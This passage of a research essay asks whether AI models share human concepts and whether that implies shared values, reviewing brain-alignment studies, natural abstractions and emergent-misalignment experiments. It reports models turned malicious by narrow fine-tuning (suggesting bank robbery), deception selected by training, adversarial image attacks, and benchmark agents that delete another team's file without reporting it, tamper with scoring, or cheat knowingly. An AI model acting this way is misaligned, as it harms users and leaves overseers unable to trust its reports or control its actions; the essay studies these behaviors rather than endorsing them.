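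Koepke and colleagues also compared the networks on a standard collection of labelled photographs, with long descriptions as captions. On CKA, which mostly reflects broad differences, the similarity between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the similarity between vision models. On a distance-based measure that takes the whole ordering into account, it reached only 51 to 58%. More detailed descriptions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. Within single categories, such as pictures of one breed of dog, the similarity between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of that between vision models, which fits less well with the idea that they share only coarse structure.

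It is also unclear whether newer language models are still converging with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But they used the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the comparison with 21 language models and better captions. The models' similarity to a vision network then correlated at 0.66 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The result hardly changed when the better captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so the difference seems to come from the captions' quality rather than their length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics.

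The best scores for image and text networks in this study were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data. Both numbers are hard to interpret. Herbst and colleagues found that some separately trained networks scored higher than CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. So a system can have a low score and still be able to connect words with pictures.

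*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic problem that what the Platonic hypothesis describes as a representation of the world may be a spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions rules out agreement by pure chance, but two networks could still agree because both respond to something superficial, such as whether a Wikipedia article is about a place or a person. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks, which would also be a better test of shared concepts.

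### Convergence that depends on the learner

According to a third theory, learners do converge, but the world alone probably doesn't explain why. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares learning with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, although their ancestors looked very different, because both have to swim fast without wasting energy. But this body shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks.

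In the same way, the post argues, learners develop similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures and there are only a few good solutions. Nearly all learners are under pressure to compress what they know, because memory and computation are always limited. An exact description of an apple's atoms would take about 10^25 numbers, but a learner that treats the apple as an object often needs only a handful, such as its position and momentum. On this argument, nearly all learners should have concepts such as objects, causes and numbers. Other concepts depend on a learner's senses, the size of the things it deals with, or whether it learned from human data.

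The main example is the adversarial image. A standard image classifier labels a photograph of an apple "apple", as people do. An attacker then changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, in the direction that makes the network more likely to label the image "toaster". Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 150,000 color values. If the change to each value raises the score for "toaster" by only 0.0001, the changes together raise it by 15, which could easily be enough to make the network confident in that label. People still see an apple, so the network's concept was already different from the human one, even though the two agreed on ordinary photographs.

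The post then describes a defence by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required consistent answers. These networks were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. Ordinary photographs were therefore enough to produce a humanlike concept of a mountain, but only in a network with the right design. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) similarly found signs of convergence in the representations of networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, but the networks' architecture limited it.

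Several commenters doubted that convergent and natural abstractions differ. One complained that the post doesn't explain how a feature of the world could differ from an abstraction that many learners use. The commenter thought the pressures that matter are the universal ones, to predict well and to use few resources. If learners need to share more than that, the natural abstraction hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. This is a fair point about concepts such as "object", where the two theories predict the same thing. Their predictions differ in cases like the apple, where networks could predict the labels of ordinary photographs very well without acquiring the human concept.

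A second commenter said the difference between natural and convergent groups lies in how learners measure similarity. A very dark red and a very dark green are close together if we describe colors by their amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart if we describe them by hue. Natural groups require a natural way of measuring similarity, but learners can converge on the same groups just because they happen to measure it in similar ways. A third commenter replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory, which doesn't depend on how we choose to measure similarity. The second answered that nobody has yet shown this to be enough. This dispute is unresolved, as is the similar one about thermometers.

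### Which convergence would survive strong optimization?

Strong optimization means searching hard for whatever scores highest on some measure, as an attacker does when looking for the image that a network scores highest as a toaster. Of the three theories, the natural abstraction hypothesis in its strong form predicts that shared concepts would survive strong optimization, because they come from the world rather than from the particular learner. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that general-purpose systems will converge further as they become more capable, though Huh and colleagues make an exception for single-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts that agreement between learners could break down under strong optimization. According to the post, this is why the difference matters for whether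 an AI's concept of goodness can be trusted.

The mathematics of natural latents gives less protection here than the hypothesis suggests. Two learners could estimate the bias of a coin from 1,000 flips, one by counting all the heads and the other by counting only those in odd-numbered flips. With a real coin, their estimates would nearly always be close. But somebody who can choose the results could put heads in every odd position and tails in every even one. The first learner would then estimate a bias of 0.5 and the second a bias of 1. Both learners have the right concept, but their ways of recognizing it work only for sequences produced by real coins, and an optimizer looks for the cases where such methods fail.

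Adversarial images are direct evidence about optimization, and for standard classifiers they favor the convergent abstraction hypothesis. A believer in natural abstractions could reply that these networks learned from isolated photographs, whereas people learn from moving scenes, so the networks may not have had enough information to find the natural concept. Fort and colleagues don't settle this, because they changed the design of the networks but not the kind of scenes the networks learned from. A better test would be to train networks on more and richer data without building in any feature of human vision. If the attacks that still worked then looked meaningful to people, that would suggest that the human concept comes from the world.

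## Is the match inherited from human text?

A language model learns about the world mostly from what people have written, so its humanlike representations could be copies of ours. Theories of convergence instead assume that the model and the brain learn about the same world separately. If a student copies her classmates' answer, her agreement with them is no evidence that the answer is right. Whether the model's concepts are copies also matters in practice, because developers increasingly train models on things other than human text.

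### Learning from the outputs of other minds

Cannell's argument starts from distillation, a way of copying one neural network into another. Engineers can do this without looking inside the first network, by recording its outputs for many inputs and training a second network to produce the same outputs. In his 2023 essay, Cannell argued that training on internet text works the same way, because the text records the outputs of human brains, and a model that learns to predict it becomes a partial copy of the minds that wrote it. As evidence, he cited the models' humanlike weaknesses. They could write poems but struggled to multiply numbers, and they were susceptible to flattery.

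A language model gets much less information about a writer's mind than a distilled network gets about the network it copies. In distillation, engineers record the original network's inputs as well as its outputs, while a restaurant review contains the writer's verdict on the soup (the output) but not its taste (the input).

*Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (Hammond, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a predictor of human text will "in the limit" learn the function that generated the text, which Hammond identifies with the brain's language networks. Memorized phrases don't help a model predict sentences that nobody has written before, so it has to find regularities. Hammond argues that there are many bad ways to compress data but only a few good ones, and that the brain is extremely efficient. He also suggests that a model might have to represent guilt or anger to predict what guilty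 or angry people write.

Real models have not reached the limit, and the early plateau of the brain match in *From Language to Cognition* doesn't clearly support his view. If better prediction brought models closer to the brain's own function, we might expect the match to keep rising, although noisy recordings could hide a small improvement.

### The same text from different mechanisms

People can also produce the same text by different methods. Someone who writes "17 × 24 = 408" may have multiplied in columns, used a calculator or copied it from a book. A model could learn to predict "408" by any of these methods or by one that no person uses. This is the same problem dxu raised about predicting a friend without simulating the friend's brain.

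Mistakes help narrow down which method a writer used. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in columns and forgets to carry the 2 gets 388, an answer that a calculator would never give. Representing the method behind such mistakes would help a model predict many of them. The distillation argument is therefore strongest where writing contains traces of the writer's thinking, such as errors or explanations. Even then, a model might represent column multiplication only as something people do, and use another method for its own calculations.

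Real language models can match the brain somewhat less closely without getting much worse at predicting text. The low-match models that Merlin and Toneva trained predicted text about as well as the control models did.

### A match that both explanations predict

A simple calculation shows why a brain match in a language model can't tell us whether the model copied its concepts. Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change the odds between two explanations:

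new odds = old odds × P(observation if the world forces these concepts) / P(observation if the concepts were copied)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone considers two explanations for the match equally likely. Either any good learner would acquire these concepts because of how the world is, or the model copied them from human text. If a language model has a 0.9 chance of matching the brain under either explanation, the match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, so they stay at 1 to 1. Testing more language models of the same kind wouldn't help tell the explanations apart.

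Now suppose researchers test a system that was never trained on human text. The chance of a match might be 0.7 if the world leads learners to the same concepts, and 0.2 if human text is the main source of those concepts. A match would then favor the first explanation by 3.5 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to about 78%. Without a match, its probability would fall from 50% to about 27%.

The match in language models is still evidence against other possibilities, such as thoroughly alien representations. If models with such representations had only a 0.3 chance of matching, a match would favor either of the two explanations over alien representations by 3 to 1. Cannell can use the match against Yudkowsky's picture of alien minds if the brain scores are sensitive enough to detect alien representations. The two explanations can also both be true, for different concepts.

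### Proteins, photographs and video games

Parra tested three models that had learned to fill in missing pieces of protein sequences, much as BERT fills in missing words. The brain data came from six people reading 243 sentences. The protein models' brain scores were 0.03 or less, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text. A BERT-like design and training goal therefore aren't enough to produce the match.

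The protein models' low scores don't show that language models copy their concepts from people. A protein model is trained without human text, but it also has no information about dogs, kitchens or weather, so it should fail under either explanation. Its vocabulary consists mainly of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so it may have scored low simply because it could encode very little of an English sentence.

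A better test needs a system that learns about the everyday world without text. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used DINOv3, a family of vision models that learn from pictures without captions or labels. They trained their own models, which let them vary the size, the amount of training and the type of picture separately, whereas Shen and colleagues compared existing models that differed in many ways at once.

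The researchers compared the models with fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom saw 10,000 photographs, and with MEG recordings of four others. Training raised the largest model's average correlation with the fMRI data from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation reached about 0.45 in the best voxel. The match extended beyond the visual areas into parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They also trained three identical networks on 10 million pictures each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more closely during training, but the network trained on ordinary photographs matched it best.

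This result, given odds of 3.5 to 1 in the invented example, favors the world as a source of shared representations. But people had chosen much of what the model saw, because the ordinary photographs in the study came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, a standard research collection. If this indirect copying raised the chance of a match from 0.2 to 0.5, the odds would fall to 1.4 to 1. The satellite and cell images are less open to this objection, and Raugel and colleagues think the results from them support a partial match in early visual areas. These findings don't show whether a system without text would acquire concepts such as a debt or a promise.

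In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of people learning unfamiliar video games in which colored squares stood for objects with unknown rules. They compared language models trained to reason step by step with agents that had learned the games from scratch by reinforcement learning. The language models predicted brain activity about ten times better. In visual areas, the strongest language models reached correlations of 0.07 to 0.10, while the agents stayed below 0.015.

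The agents trained without human text scored only about as well as a language model with random weights. This could be because the match is copied from human text, but it could also be because the agents had experience only of the games, whereas the human players had a lifetime of experience with objects, obstacles and pursuit. A fairer test would give an agent broad experience of a physical world before it played.

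### What later training does to the match

If the match comes from human text, later training on something else might weaken it. The first studies of later training found that it strengthened the match instead. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reported that instruction tuning raised brain match by 6.2% on average. Two of its three data sets were the passages and stories from the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. On those data sets, simple features such as sentence position can explain much of a brain score.

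Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared the distances between sentences in 23 models with those in the brains of five people. Of the 14 models given further training, 13 had higher similarity scores than the models they were built from. The gains were small. The score for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights rose from 0.257 to 0.276 after training on example answers and human preferences, and the standard deviation of each score was about 0.016.

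Gao and colleagues later found no such benefit in people reading naturally. Both studies included Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA, so the disagreement probably comes from the brain data or the methods rather than the choice of models. For films, however, *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that tuned video models matched viewers' brain activity about 15% better than multimodal models without instruction tuning.

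An average over the brain can also hide changes in particular regions. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made six "experts" from each of three language models, on topics such as numbers, space and social life. Compared with the other experts, each tended to predict activity best in the brain regions associated with its topic, but the overall match hardly changed. Telling a model to concentrate on a topic had this effect even without changing its weights, so a brain score depends on the model's instructions as well as on what it has learned.

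Hammond hopes later training will strengthen the match. He notes evidence that instruction tuning improves the match with the default mode network, a set of regions active in imagination and other inward-looking thought, and asks what brainlike functions much longer training might bring out. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) studied this network in 170 people thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. They compared several versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. All the versions matched the brain about equally well while reading the question. Once they began to answer, the match with brain activity behind the more creative ideas was negative for a version trained on another model's written reasoning and stayed positive for a version trained for creativity.

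That reasoning version was trained on synthetic data, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But it is uncertain whether this caused it to lean towards the less creative responses, because in a second family of models, a version trained on mathematics without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning leaned the same way.

The game studies suggest that reasoning models can still match the brain, but they don't suggest that the reasoning itself matches it. Botos and colleagues measured each model's activity before it produced any output, so their scores reflect how it represented the state of the game. They also didn't compare the models with versions that lacked reasoning training, so they couldn't isolate the effect of that training. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning using the same set of recordings in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language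 and action models*. In Qwen3.5, they found that representations from the written reasoning tended to match the brain less well than those from the chosen action.

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from behavior. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual responses. Models predicted these responses less well after instruction tuning, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and after reasoning training, by 0.14. These differences are small, but the loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the versions without this later training got better at predicting people.

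### How long would humanlike concepts last?

If the world forces humanlike concepts on learners, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, these concepts should survive a change of training data as long as the new training still involves the things they describe. A robot that learns by handling objects, for example, should keep the concept of a solid object, and relearn it if it were lost. The convergent abstraction hypothesis instead predicts that a concept's survival depends on whether the pressures that produced it continue.

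Concepts copied from human text have no such support. They should last as long as later training rewards them or doesn't affect them, and drift when another way of representing things earns more reward. Synthetic data might slow the drift, because text written by a model still contains concepts the model learned from human text. But developers usually select synthetic data for correct answers, not for humanlike reasoning.

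The results of Binz and colleagues fit the copying explanation quite well, since training on human text made the models more humanlike and later training made them less so. Binz and colleagues also report that the human biases of early language models, the sort of evidence Cannell relied on, tend to disappear with more extensive later training. But these findings don't refute the other explanation, because nothing about the world requires a learner to make human errors, and a model could stop making them while keeping human concepts.

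Later training can also make a model more humanlike. Researchers made Centaur by training a Llama model further on people's choices in experiments, and it became better at predicting what people do in new tasks. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, it also predicted brain activity better than the original Llama, although the extra training used no brain data. Developers who want to preserve humanlike concepts could therefore try adding more human data.

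Researchers could test whether a model's humanlike concepts are only copied from human text or are also supported by the world. They could train a language model for a long time in a rich simulated world, without any further human text, and test its concepts at intervals. If the world supports the concepts, the model may lose some of their humanlike character at first, but that loss should level off. If they are only copies, the loss should continue wherever the training rewards something else. The result could easily differ between concepts, because training in a simulated world without people would often reinforce "solid object" but hardly ever "promise".

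## Would shared concepts mean shared values?

A language model that has the human concept of a promise can tell promises from predictions, infer what a promise commits someone to, and recognize a broken promise in an unfamiliar situation. It might still break its own promises whenever doing so benefits it. Con artists do this, and they need to understand promises well because their work depends on predicting when people will trust them.

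Step 4 of the argument, from human concepts to human values, combines four things, and a system can have some of them without having them all. It can have the concepts that human values are about, such as promises, pain and freedom. It can have a concept of the values themselves, so that it can work out what people would consider wrong. Those values can influence its choices. And they can keep doing so under pressure, for example when breaking a promise would earn the system a large reward. Con artists understand what other people value, but that doesn't make them honest. Most other people usually keep their promises, but not under every pressure.

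### The same predictions with different goals

Cannell gives one of the simplest counterexamples to step 4, in which agents share a model of the world but might kill each other. The agents are versions of AIXI, an imaginary machine that combines the perfect predictions of a Solomonoff inductor with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

In simplified form, such an agent calculates the value of each possible action as

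value of action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given the action) × reward(outcome)

and takes the action with the highest value. The model of the world supplies only the probabilities. In an invented example, two agents both predict that felling a forest would yield 1,000 tonnes of timber and destroy 200 nests. The first agent's reward function counts 1 for each tonne and −1 for each nest. Felling the forest is then worth 800, so this agent fells it. The second agent's function counts −10 for each nest, which makes felling worth −1,000, so this agent protects the forest and has a reason to disable the other. Both would predict equally well how upset the local people would be. Someone who examined only the agents' predictions couldn't tell them apart.

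Language models aren't built from two such separate parts. In a discussion of whether language models distil human thought, one participant argued that planning always mixes description with evaluation, so a system that learns to plan as humans do should pick up some human values too. The argument has some merit. Someone planning a trip for elderly parents rejects the cheap flight at four in the morning, often without saying why, and a model that learned from many such plans would probably reject it too. But human text also contains the plans of swindlers and tyrants, which reflect their own values. Learning to plan from human text could therefore give a model many sets of values without determining which it acts on.

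People can also share concepts without sharing motives. Two parents fighting over custody can share the concept of a child's welfare, and two armies can share the concept of a homeland. In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a commenter pointed out that people have the concepts of selfishness and altruism but are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. On this view, people use concepts to categorize the world, but their instincts determine what motivates them.

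Most people have fairly similar values, since hardly anyone wants to see strangers suffer for no reason. But people also share drives, bodies and childhoods, so their agreement isn't evidence that shared concepts alone would produce shared values.

### Could alignment happen by default?

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, has described how an AI might come to share human values without any special effort by its developers. He calls this "alignment by default" and gave it about a 10% chance. He is much more confident in some premises of his argument than in others.

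He first distinguishes containing information about values from making those values easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so it would have to contain information about their values. But an engineer who wanted to build a machine that pursued those values wouldn't know which molecules to look at.

Wentworth's next premise is that real networks are more convenient than this. Networks that learn without labels often have a single unit, or a direction combining a few units, that responds to trees. He thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of what matters at a distance, and a learner with limited computing power needs such summaries.

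Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. A network that represents people should therefore contain a fairly simple representation of what they value. He put the chance of this at about 70% for a broad class of systems trained to predict.

The last premise concerns training such a network on data about what people want, which are always an imperfect stand-in for human values. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and approve a convincing falsehood in 2% of cases. A chatbot that aimed at true and helpful answers would then score slightly lower than one that aimed at the raters' approval. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy to reveal this difference. If the network already represents human values in a simple form, using that representation may be the easiest way to score well, and training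 may lead the network to do so.

This requires data that are good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how the ratings came about. The difference between the two aims would show up about twice in 100 ratings, where random mistakes could easily hide it, but about 20,000 times in a million. Wentworth warns that there may be no amount or quality of data that meets both requirements. He also worries about deception, which can arise unintentionally if developers keep whichever systems seem to behave well, because this selects for the appearance of good behavior.

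He gave this last premise a 10 to 20% chance, assuming the network does have a simple representation of human values. Multiplying by 70% gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He roughly halved that figure for the long run, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody could be sure it was aligned.

These are one person's rough guesses, but they show how little the first three steps of the argument can contribute. Proof that every language model contains a simple representation of human values would raise Wentworth's estimate only from about 10% to between 10 and 20%. Most of his doubt is about whether training would make the system act on that representation. Developers now do something similar, training models first on text and then on people's ratings. But they collect large numbers of ratings, and their models are very good at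 modelling people, which probably makes it easier to train a model to pursue the raters' approval instead of the values behind it.

### The things people value and how they weigh them

Wentworth later qualified the claim about values. Replying to a summary of his view, he said he had meant that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are very likely natural abstractions. He wrote that his 70% had covered both this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and that he would now say at least 85%. He was less certain whether human values themselves are natural abstractions. This changed his original claim, because the essay had applied the 70% to a simple representation of the values themselves.

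People from very different cultures can share a concept of liberty. They can recognize when somebody is free to act as they choose, and can argue about liberty because they mean the same thing by it. But they disagree about why it matters and how much of it to give up for safety or equality. Wentworth considered such disagreement between cultures the main reason to doubt that human values are a natural abstraction.

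An AI could therefore understand liberty, pain and family much as people do and still weigh them in a way no person would. In the forest example, both agents had the concept of a nest and differed only in how much a nest counted. The odd-one-out tests and most of the brain studies measure, at best, the concepts an AI has, so even a perfect result would not show how much each one counts in its decisions.

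### What the brain recordings leave out

The brain studies provide especially little evidence about motives because the best evidence of a match between language models and the brain comes from the language network. Neuroscientists link reward and motivation to other regions, such as the ventral striatum deep inside the brain and the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. Even perfect recordings of the reward regions during these studies would reveal little about how people decide between things they want, because volunteers who listen to a podcast have nothing to gain or lose and no choices to make.

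A match in the reward regions would also be hard to interpret. Suppose volunteers play for money in a scanner, and their ventral striatum responds whenever they win. An encoding model could probably predict the response from a language model's representation of the sentence "You have won 50 dollars", since text contains a lot of information about how people feel about money. That would show that the language model represents what people want, but not that it wants anything similar.

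Few researchers seem to have compared language models with brain activity during moral judgement. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, believed they were the first to do so. They used fMRI recordings of people who read about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated how wrong each was. They tried to improve four small BERT-type models by training them on these recordings, on a test of commonsense moral judgement, or on both.

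Brain scores didn't significantly improve. The score of the largest model, with 864 million weights, was 0.271 before the extra training and between 0.237 and 0.273 afterwards, depending on what it was trained on and in which order. Training on the recordings didn't consistently raise accuracy on the moral test either. With one model, the best run reached 91.8% after training on the test's own examples alone and 91.4% when the researchers added the brain data. The models also predicted the regions for moral reasoning no better than visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control, so what the encoding models had picked up wasn't specific to morality.

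This is a weak negative result. The models were small and old, the same model's accuracy varied greatly between runs, and Karpov and colleagues themselves attribute the result to a shortage of brain data on moral reasoning. Their test also measured whether a model can label acts as right or wrong, which a person can do without caring about acting morally.

So far, there is little reason to expect that tuning a language model on brain data would make it safer. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that a closer brain match could make AI safer and more trustworthy, but they tested only language skills. The most encouraging result comes from vision research. Karpov and colleagues report that Dapello and colleagues trained an image network using brain recordings from macaques, and that it then matched human brain data better and was harder to fool with adversarial images. Resistance to such attacks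 matters for safety, but it concerns what a network recognizes rather than what goals it pursues.

### Bad advice and bank robbery

Experiments on the models themselves provide better evidence about step 4. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model a short extra round of training. The training data were 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

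In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice in the same areas had no such effect.

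The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. A score contains far too little information to describe a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues think the training may draw on a representation the model already has.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, the method Lepori and colleagues applied to brain data, and compared GPT-4o's features before and after the bad training. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned models removed much of the misbehavior. They could also reverse the effect of the insecure code by training the model on about 200 harmless examples.

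These experiments support the view that language models have a concept of badness more directly than any brain score does. Bank robbery and bad advice about brakes have little in common except that people disapprove of both. If training a model on one leads to the other, the model probably groups them in a similar way, and the changes to the feature show that this grouping affects what the model does. But the same experiments count against inferring values from concepts, because the concept was presumably there all along and a little training determined whether the model acted well or badly.

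*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge from conduct even more clearly. The researchers trained a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on slightly wrong mathematics, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurdly wrong mathematics. After training, the model gave wrong answers to open questions, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answers a higher probability.

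The researchers then taught the model single false facts in two ways. The first used instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false, and the second used descriptions of a whole world in which the fact was true. The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment was also higher when the model still represented the true fact more strongly (r = 0.96 on one set of questions). The researchers conclude that models become misaligned when they assert what they don't believe. If so, misalignment in these models depended on their keeping a concept of truth while being trained to contradict it.

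The two studies conflict on one point. Wang and colleagues found slightly less misalignment in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in models trained on subtly wrong advice. This may be partly because the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the researchers' grading counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

### Is there a single direction from good to bad?

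Language models may contain one general direction from good to bad, and training may move them either way along it. Soligo and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025. They compared the representations of several misaligned models with those of normal ones, and the differences pointed in almost the same direction even though the misaligned models had learned from different kinds of bad advice.

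*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the relevant directions exist before the bad training. Nadaf found a small set of them in a model with 14 billion weights and blocked them during training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model that had never received the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so misalignment may have fallen only because the training failed. The directions came from an instruction-tuned model, so instruction tuning, rather than next-token training, may have created them.

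Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that misalignment has a general direction. They measured how closely the directions from different misaligned models agree, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The figure was 0.77 for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

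When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, rewriting bad advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. They could also use the original model's representations to predict which questions would get malicious answers. The closer a question's representation was to those of the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They interpret emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization from the training data rather than a switch to an evil character.

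Other results also suggest that emergent misalignment is more complicated than a single switch. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that bad training strengthens several features, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and that increasing a single feature could make as many as 62% of a model's answers misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers and still identified as aligned AI systems.

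Models plausibly have one or more broad representations of badness, which cover some kinds of wrongdoing better than others and depend partly on superficial features such as format. A human concept of wrongness doesn't depend on whether someone writes bad advice as a sentence or as code. So the evidence that models have a concept of badness also shows that it differs from ours in places.

### Does having the concept make values easier to instil?

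Optimists can accept all this and still find the shared concepts reassuring. A manager can tell a new employee not to cheat because the employee already knows what cheating is. Otherwise, the manager would have to list every forbidden act and would certainly forget some. If models have the concept too, developers only need to target it in training. Cannell adds that human text contains plans and value judgements, so a model can partly acquire human values by learning to predict it. Developers can influence which values it acquires by choosing the text. He doesn't think this guarantees alignment, but he considers it much more hopeful than having to build values from scratch.

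Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this reply in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They took a model of 7 billion weights that they had trained only to be helpful, and trained it further on 500 examples of good responses to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. The model became safer across a broad range of categories, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Good behavior can therefore generalize from narrow training, as bad behavior does.

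The model may have learned something narrower than goodness, like "turn down requests of this type", because the training examples and the safety test all involved responding to harmful requests. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that training affects similar questions most.

The experiment also shows that training can lead a model to more than one version of "good". Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the example responses according to four sets of principles. One was based on consequences, one on duties, and one on virtues such as honesty, while the fourth described an agent that leaves its ultimate goals to humans. Each set led to the corresponding moral outlook. For example, a model trained on consequence-based responses about harassment came to agree more with other consequence-based statements. The versions that worked best on familiar kinds of request didn't always carry over best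 to new kinds. Developers who train a model toward a concept of goodness therefore still have to choose which one, and they can't tell from ordinary tests how well it will work on unfamiliar requests.

Values that are easy to instil may also be easy to remove. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from bad training after only a few good examples. The recovery depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. The optimists are probably right that a model needs less training when it already has the relevant concept, but this helps anyone who trains the model, whatever their aims.

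### Cheating by models that know the rules

The models people use today also differ greatly in how they behave. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Cheating in these tests also includes tampering with whatever scores the task.

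| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, so the order of the best models could easily change. But chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

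All these models learned from enormous amounts of human text, and presumably any of them could explain what cheating is and why people object to it. Yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80, and by about 8 among Google's models alone, so sharing the concept doesn't seem to be enough to make them behave alike. Most of the difference probably comes from later training, where developers reward some kinds of behavior and discourage others.

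The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of hacking skills, in which models had to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI infers that the details of training matter a good deal, not just capability.

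Another possible explanation is that the models don't apply the concept as people do. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it had been allowed. Some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, in which case the problem would lie partly in the concept and not only in the motive. But a missing concept doesn't easily explain other cases AISI found, in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

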